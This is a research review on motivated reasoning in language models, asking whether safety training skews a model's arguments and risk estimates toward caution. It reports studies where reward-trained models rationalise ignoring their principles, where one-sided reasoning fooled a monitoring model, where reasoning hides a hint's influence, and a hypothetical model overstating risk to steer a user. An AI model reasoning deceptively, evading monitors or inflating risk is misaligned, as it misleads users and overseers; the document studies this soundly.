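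*Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) treats beliefs as goods that people value for comfort or motivation, and for which they give up some accuracy. In its model, a person receives good or bad news, acts on what she remembers of it, and later learns the truth. Remembering bad news as good makes the wait more pleasant or keeps her working, but leads to worse decisions. Knowing that she does this only partly corrects her beliefs. Suppose the news is bad half the time and she remembers 60% of bad news as good. When she remembers good news, the chance that it really was good is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%. Even if she lowers her confidence to 62.5%, she is still far too optimistic when she has misremembered bad news.

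Motivated beliefs can also be pessimistic. Bénabou and Tirole describe students who attribute past successes to easy exams so that they will study for the next one. The direction of a motivated belief, they argue, depends on what is useful to the person, whereas a built-in error always has the same direction.

Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance that the woman with the sore calf has a clot, but a model's answer puts it at 30%. Several processes could have produced that number.

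| | How the model reaches 30% | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | It estimates 10% but says 30% so that she will see a doctor | 10% |
| Honest error | It has the wrong figure for how often flights cause clots | 30% |
| Motivated reasoning | It favours sending her to a doctor and considers only the signs of a clot | 30% |

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) distinguishes motivated reasoning from a written explanation that misstates the cause of the model's answer. A model could reason one-sidedly and report that reasoning accurately. It could also weigh the evidence fairly but then cite the swelling when the length of the flight had decided its answer.

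### From a one-sided argument to a probability

Most current models reason in writing before they answer, and each new word depends on the words already written. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the process into two stages. If Q is the question, R the written reasoning and A the answer, then

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R).

The probability that a model writes a particular piece of reasoning and then gives a particular answer is the probability of writing that reasoning multiplied by the probability of giving that answer after it. Training could raise a model's estimates of danger by changing only how likely the model is to write each piece of reasoning.

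Suppose a small firm plans to move its records to a new computer system over a weekend and asks a safety-trained model how likely the move is to fail. Before any details are considered, the odds of failure are 1 to 9, or 10%. Three facts each double the odds: the schedule is tight, the staff are new and nobody has tested the backup. Another three each halve them: a rehearsal went well, the supplier has done this many times and the old system will stay running. The six facts cancel out, so the estimate should stay at 10%. If the model lists only the three facts that make failure more likely and estimates the probability from that list, the odds become 8 to 9, or 47%. Every item on the list is true and the arithmetic is correct, so the error comes entirely from the three facts the model left out.

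A perfectly coherent model would not be swayed by its own one-sided arguments. If it lists dangers but no safeguards for every plan it considers, the list contains no new information about a plan's risk and shouldn't change the model's estimate of it. So a preference can change the model's beliefs this way only if the model treats its own argument as a fair sample of the evidence.

There is some evidence that models engage in motivated reasoning. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) assigned models to opposite sides of a policy debate and privately asked each for its probability of winning after each of three speeches. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, and so average 50%, but the average was 73% after the opening speeches and 83% after the closing ones. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance of winning was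 exactly 50%, their average estimate still rose from 50% to 57%. The models could also see their opponents' speeches, but they seem to have given more weight to their own side's arguments. However, the probability of winning a debate isn't the probability that the motion is true, and a model assigned to argue for one side may express confidence as part of that role.

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing a one-sided essay affected GPT-4o's later ratings of the essay's subject. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. They then announced an unrelated task, told the model to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions", and asked it to rate Putin as a leader. Compared with the control condition, its ratings were about one standard deviation higher after a favourable essay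 and about one lower after a hostile essay. The shift was larger when the prompt said that the model could choose which essay to write, which Lehr and colleagues interpreted as an analogue of the human need for consistency.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues objected that an essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings no matter who wrote it. Lehr and colleagues, the original team, say in their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that new data answer the objection. The dispute matters for claims about selfhood, but less for the route described here, because if any one-sided text in the conversation moves the model's judgment, the model's own one-sided reasoning should too. Neither side measured a probability that could be checked against events.

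Work on confidence suggests a possible mechanism. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, found that reasoning raised the token probabilities of answers on average. It attributes this to the reasoning converging on a conclusion, which makes the final answer easy to predict from the preceding text. In the same study, however, longer reasoning went with lower confidence. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues instead that confidence grows with length, because a model that has adopted a hypothesis keeps adding text that agrees with it. Its proof assumes that the model never abandons its first hypothesis, which is roughly true of a motivated reasoner but not of a good one.

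### Rewarding the conclusion and changing the argument

Howe and Carroll tested whether reinforcement learning can produce motivated reasoning. They trained separate copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, on five tasks. One copy was rewarded for complying with harmful requests. Two gave advice on choosing between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble, one rewarded for recommending the guaranteed outcome and the other for recommending the gamble. The last two chose between a smaller payoff now and a larger one later, one rewarded for choosing the smaller payoff and the other for choosing the larger. The models reasoned before answering, but the reward depended only on their conclusion, apart from a penalty for bad formatting.

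The researchers then gave each model a "constitution", a set of written principles that conflicted with its training. The model trained to comply with harmful requests now had to consider the user's intent and the possible harm, and the one trained to recommend safe options had to favour risk.

As training went on, the models followed the principles less and their reasoning contained more excuses for ignoring them. One model argued that a racist essay would benefit society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism. Another, told to pursue long-term benefit, took the immediate payoff and wrote that it might not need the larger one in a year. A language model scored how motivated the reasoning was from 1 to 5. On a sample of 50 responses, one of the researchers gave the same score as the model in 27 cases and a score within one point in 46. Howe and Carroll also found that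 a small monitoring model sometimes approved answers when it was shown such reasoning, though it had correctly flagged the same answers without it.

Training rewarded only the answer, but arguments that usually led to it would have become more common too. High risk estimates can become more common in the same way when they tend to come before rewarded advice.

The test prompt may have exaggerated the effect. For the four tasks about choices, the researchers asked the model what it thought the right answer was before taking it through the principles, which invites justification after the fact. When they instead just told the models to follow the principles, the models did so more often. Motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, though less smoothly. The researchers also ran each experiment only once, on about 60 test questions.

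The copy trained to recommend safe options is the closest to a safety-trained model. Even when its instructions favoured risk, it gave reasons for choosing safety. Such reasons can be about values ("a guaranteed payment is worth more to you") or about facts ("you would probably lose"). The scores didn't separate the two, and the models never estimated any odds. The study is good evidence that rewarding a model's conclusions can bias its arguments, but it didn't test whether the biased arguments then change what the model believes.

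### Did the conclusion come first?

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for motivated reasoning in the activations of three small open models. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured one option. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an answer placed in the model's own earlier turn, or a tag hidden in the formatting. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and used only responses whose reasoning never mentioned the hint.

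Probes trained on a model's activations from just before it began reasoning could partly predict which responses would be motivated. Given one motivated response and one other, they scored the motivated one higher 65 to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When a model chose the hinted option, probes applied after the reasoning were better than GPT-5 nano, which read the full text, at telling whether the model would have chosen that option without the hint.

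Another probe predicted which option the hint had favoured. When the hint was an expert's suggestion to Qwen3-8B, the probe's accuracy at one layer was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance (25%) in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that a model may commit to an answer early, then write a justification for it.

The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Probes could recover the hinted option at the end of the reasoning even when the model had rejected it, so its presence in the activations doesn't show that the model had committed to it. The probes applied early in the reasoning might also have detected uncertainty. A model that doesn't know the answer is more likely to follow a hint, so a probe that detected hard questions could predict that the model would follow the hint before it had reached any conclusion. Following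 an expert isn't necessarily a bias either, for the same reason that deferring to a user can be sensible. Mirtaheri and Belkin didn't test whether the features their probes used cause the behaviour.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a causal test in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They found a direction in each model's activations, measured before it began reasoning, that predicted its final answer. On most tasks, this direction ranked a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case more than 90% of the time. They then pushed the activations along this direction while the model reasoned. This often flipped the answer, and the reasoning changed to match. For most models and tasks, equally large pushes in random directions flipped far fewer answers. One model, pushed towards "yes" on a question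 about sport, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

This is quite strong evidence that a favoured answer can produce false reasons. It is less conclusive about timing, because the researchers kept pushing the model towards that answer throughout its reasoning. In another experiment, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task no more than a fifth of the answers changed. But when they substituted a misleading argument on a task about spotting anachronisms, every model changed its answer more than half the time. A model can therefore have an answer ready before it reasons and still abandon it for a bad argument, as the second half of the route requires.

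How early a model reaches its conclusion depends on the question. In Cox and colleagues' study, the early probes were weakest on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped most. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, a probe could detect the final answer long before it appeared in the text. On hard science questions, the reasoning seemed to contribute to the answer, and when a model backtracked, the probes usually showed a large change in its leading answer. The results on harder questions fit Smolin and Wilder's finding that much of a model's apparent credence forms while it reasons.

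Wan and colleagues found that when small models strongly preferred an answer at the start, they wrote shorter reasoning, explained less about why the other options were wrong, and more often kept their initial answer. This resembles confirmation bias, but an easy question would also produce a strong preference and a short explanation. The cases where the models were confidently wrong at first are better evidence of bias, because reasoning did little to correct them.

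### Models with a political identity

Much of the research on motivated reasoning in people concerns politics, and several groups have tried to reproduce such reasoning in models by giving them an identity in the prompt. None of this work involves training. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies in which assigned traits such as political affiliation biased models in ways that resemble motivated reasoning. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that personas changed the political positions models expressed, and that these positions varied more in larger models. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models with no political identity generally declined to endorse messages that used persuasion techniques, while assigning models left-wing and right-wing personas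 polarised their responses.

Pate and colleagues repeated four political experiments on ten models without assigning them identities. They used the cues that had biased people, such as telling participants that they would have to justify their party affiliation. No model's answers correlated strongly with the human results. The researchers had to exclude some models from particular studies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from all four, because the models declined to answer so often.

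A model told to answer as a committed partisan is supposed to give biased answers, so its bias is not evidence that it believes them. These studies still show that models have learned to imitate motivated reasoning on request. Safety training might make a cautious persona permanent, along with that persona's one-sided reasoning.

### A cautious style or a distorted belief

The main objection to everything above is that biased text may be only a style. Training might teach a model to write long lists of dangers because raters like them, and those lists might have no effect on the model's probability estimates or actions. Howe and Carroll's scores can't rule this out, since they were based only on the text. Kunda discussed a similar objection, that results which look motivated have a more ordinary explanation.

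Some evidence suggests that text in a conversation can change a model's stated views and actions, not only its style. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views before and after they debated or read about a subject, and gave them tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a view. After ten rounds of debate on moral and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated view in 54.7% of cases and its behaviour in 40.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behaviour more often than its stated views, at 40.0% against 24.9%. Just reading political texts changed Grok 4's stated views in 27.2% of cases and its behaviour in 23.3%. But most of these questions were about what is right, so a change of values would explain the new behaviour just as well as a change of belief would.

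A direct test would measure the model's estimate separately from the argument it writes. Researchers could give a safety-trained model the firm's plan twice, once with a prewritten balanced argument and once with a one-sided argument like those the model writes itself, and ask each time for the probability that the plan fails. They would also offer the model bets on the outcome, because the probability it states might reflect its writing style rather than its belief. If the evidence supports a 10% chance of failure, the possible explanations predict different results.

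| | Estimate and bets after a balanced argument | Estimate and bets after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|
| The list of dangers is only a style | 10% | 10% |
| The list changes the model's belief | 10% | 47% |
| Training had already raised the credence to 30% | 30% | 77% |

The last row assumes that the model also takes its list at face value. Running the same test on the model from before safety training would show whether training changed how much weight the model gives an argument, or only which arguments it writes.

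This would establish that biased reasoning changes belief, but not that a preference for caution causes the bias. To test for that preference, researchers could use Bénabou and Tirole's point about direction and reverse which conclusion is the cautious one. If the woman with the sore calf asks whether to see a doctor, the cautious advice is to go, and a high probability of a clot supports it. If she asks instead whether to take a friend's blood-thinning tablets tonight, the cautious advice is to leave them alone, which a low probability of a clot supports. A model with a fixed pessimistic belief would estimate 30% both times. A motivated reasoner might estimate 30% when she asks about the doctor and 5% when she asks about the tablets, although nothing about her leg has changed.
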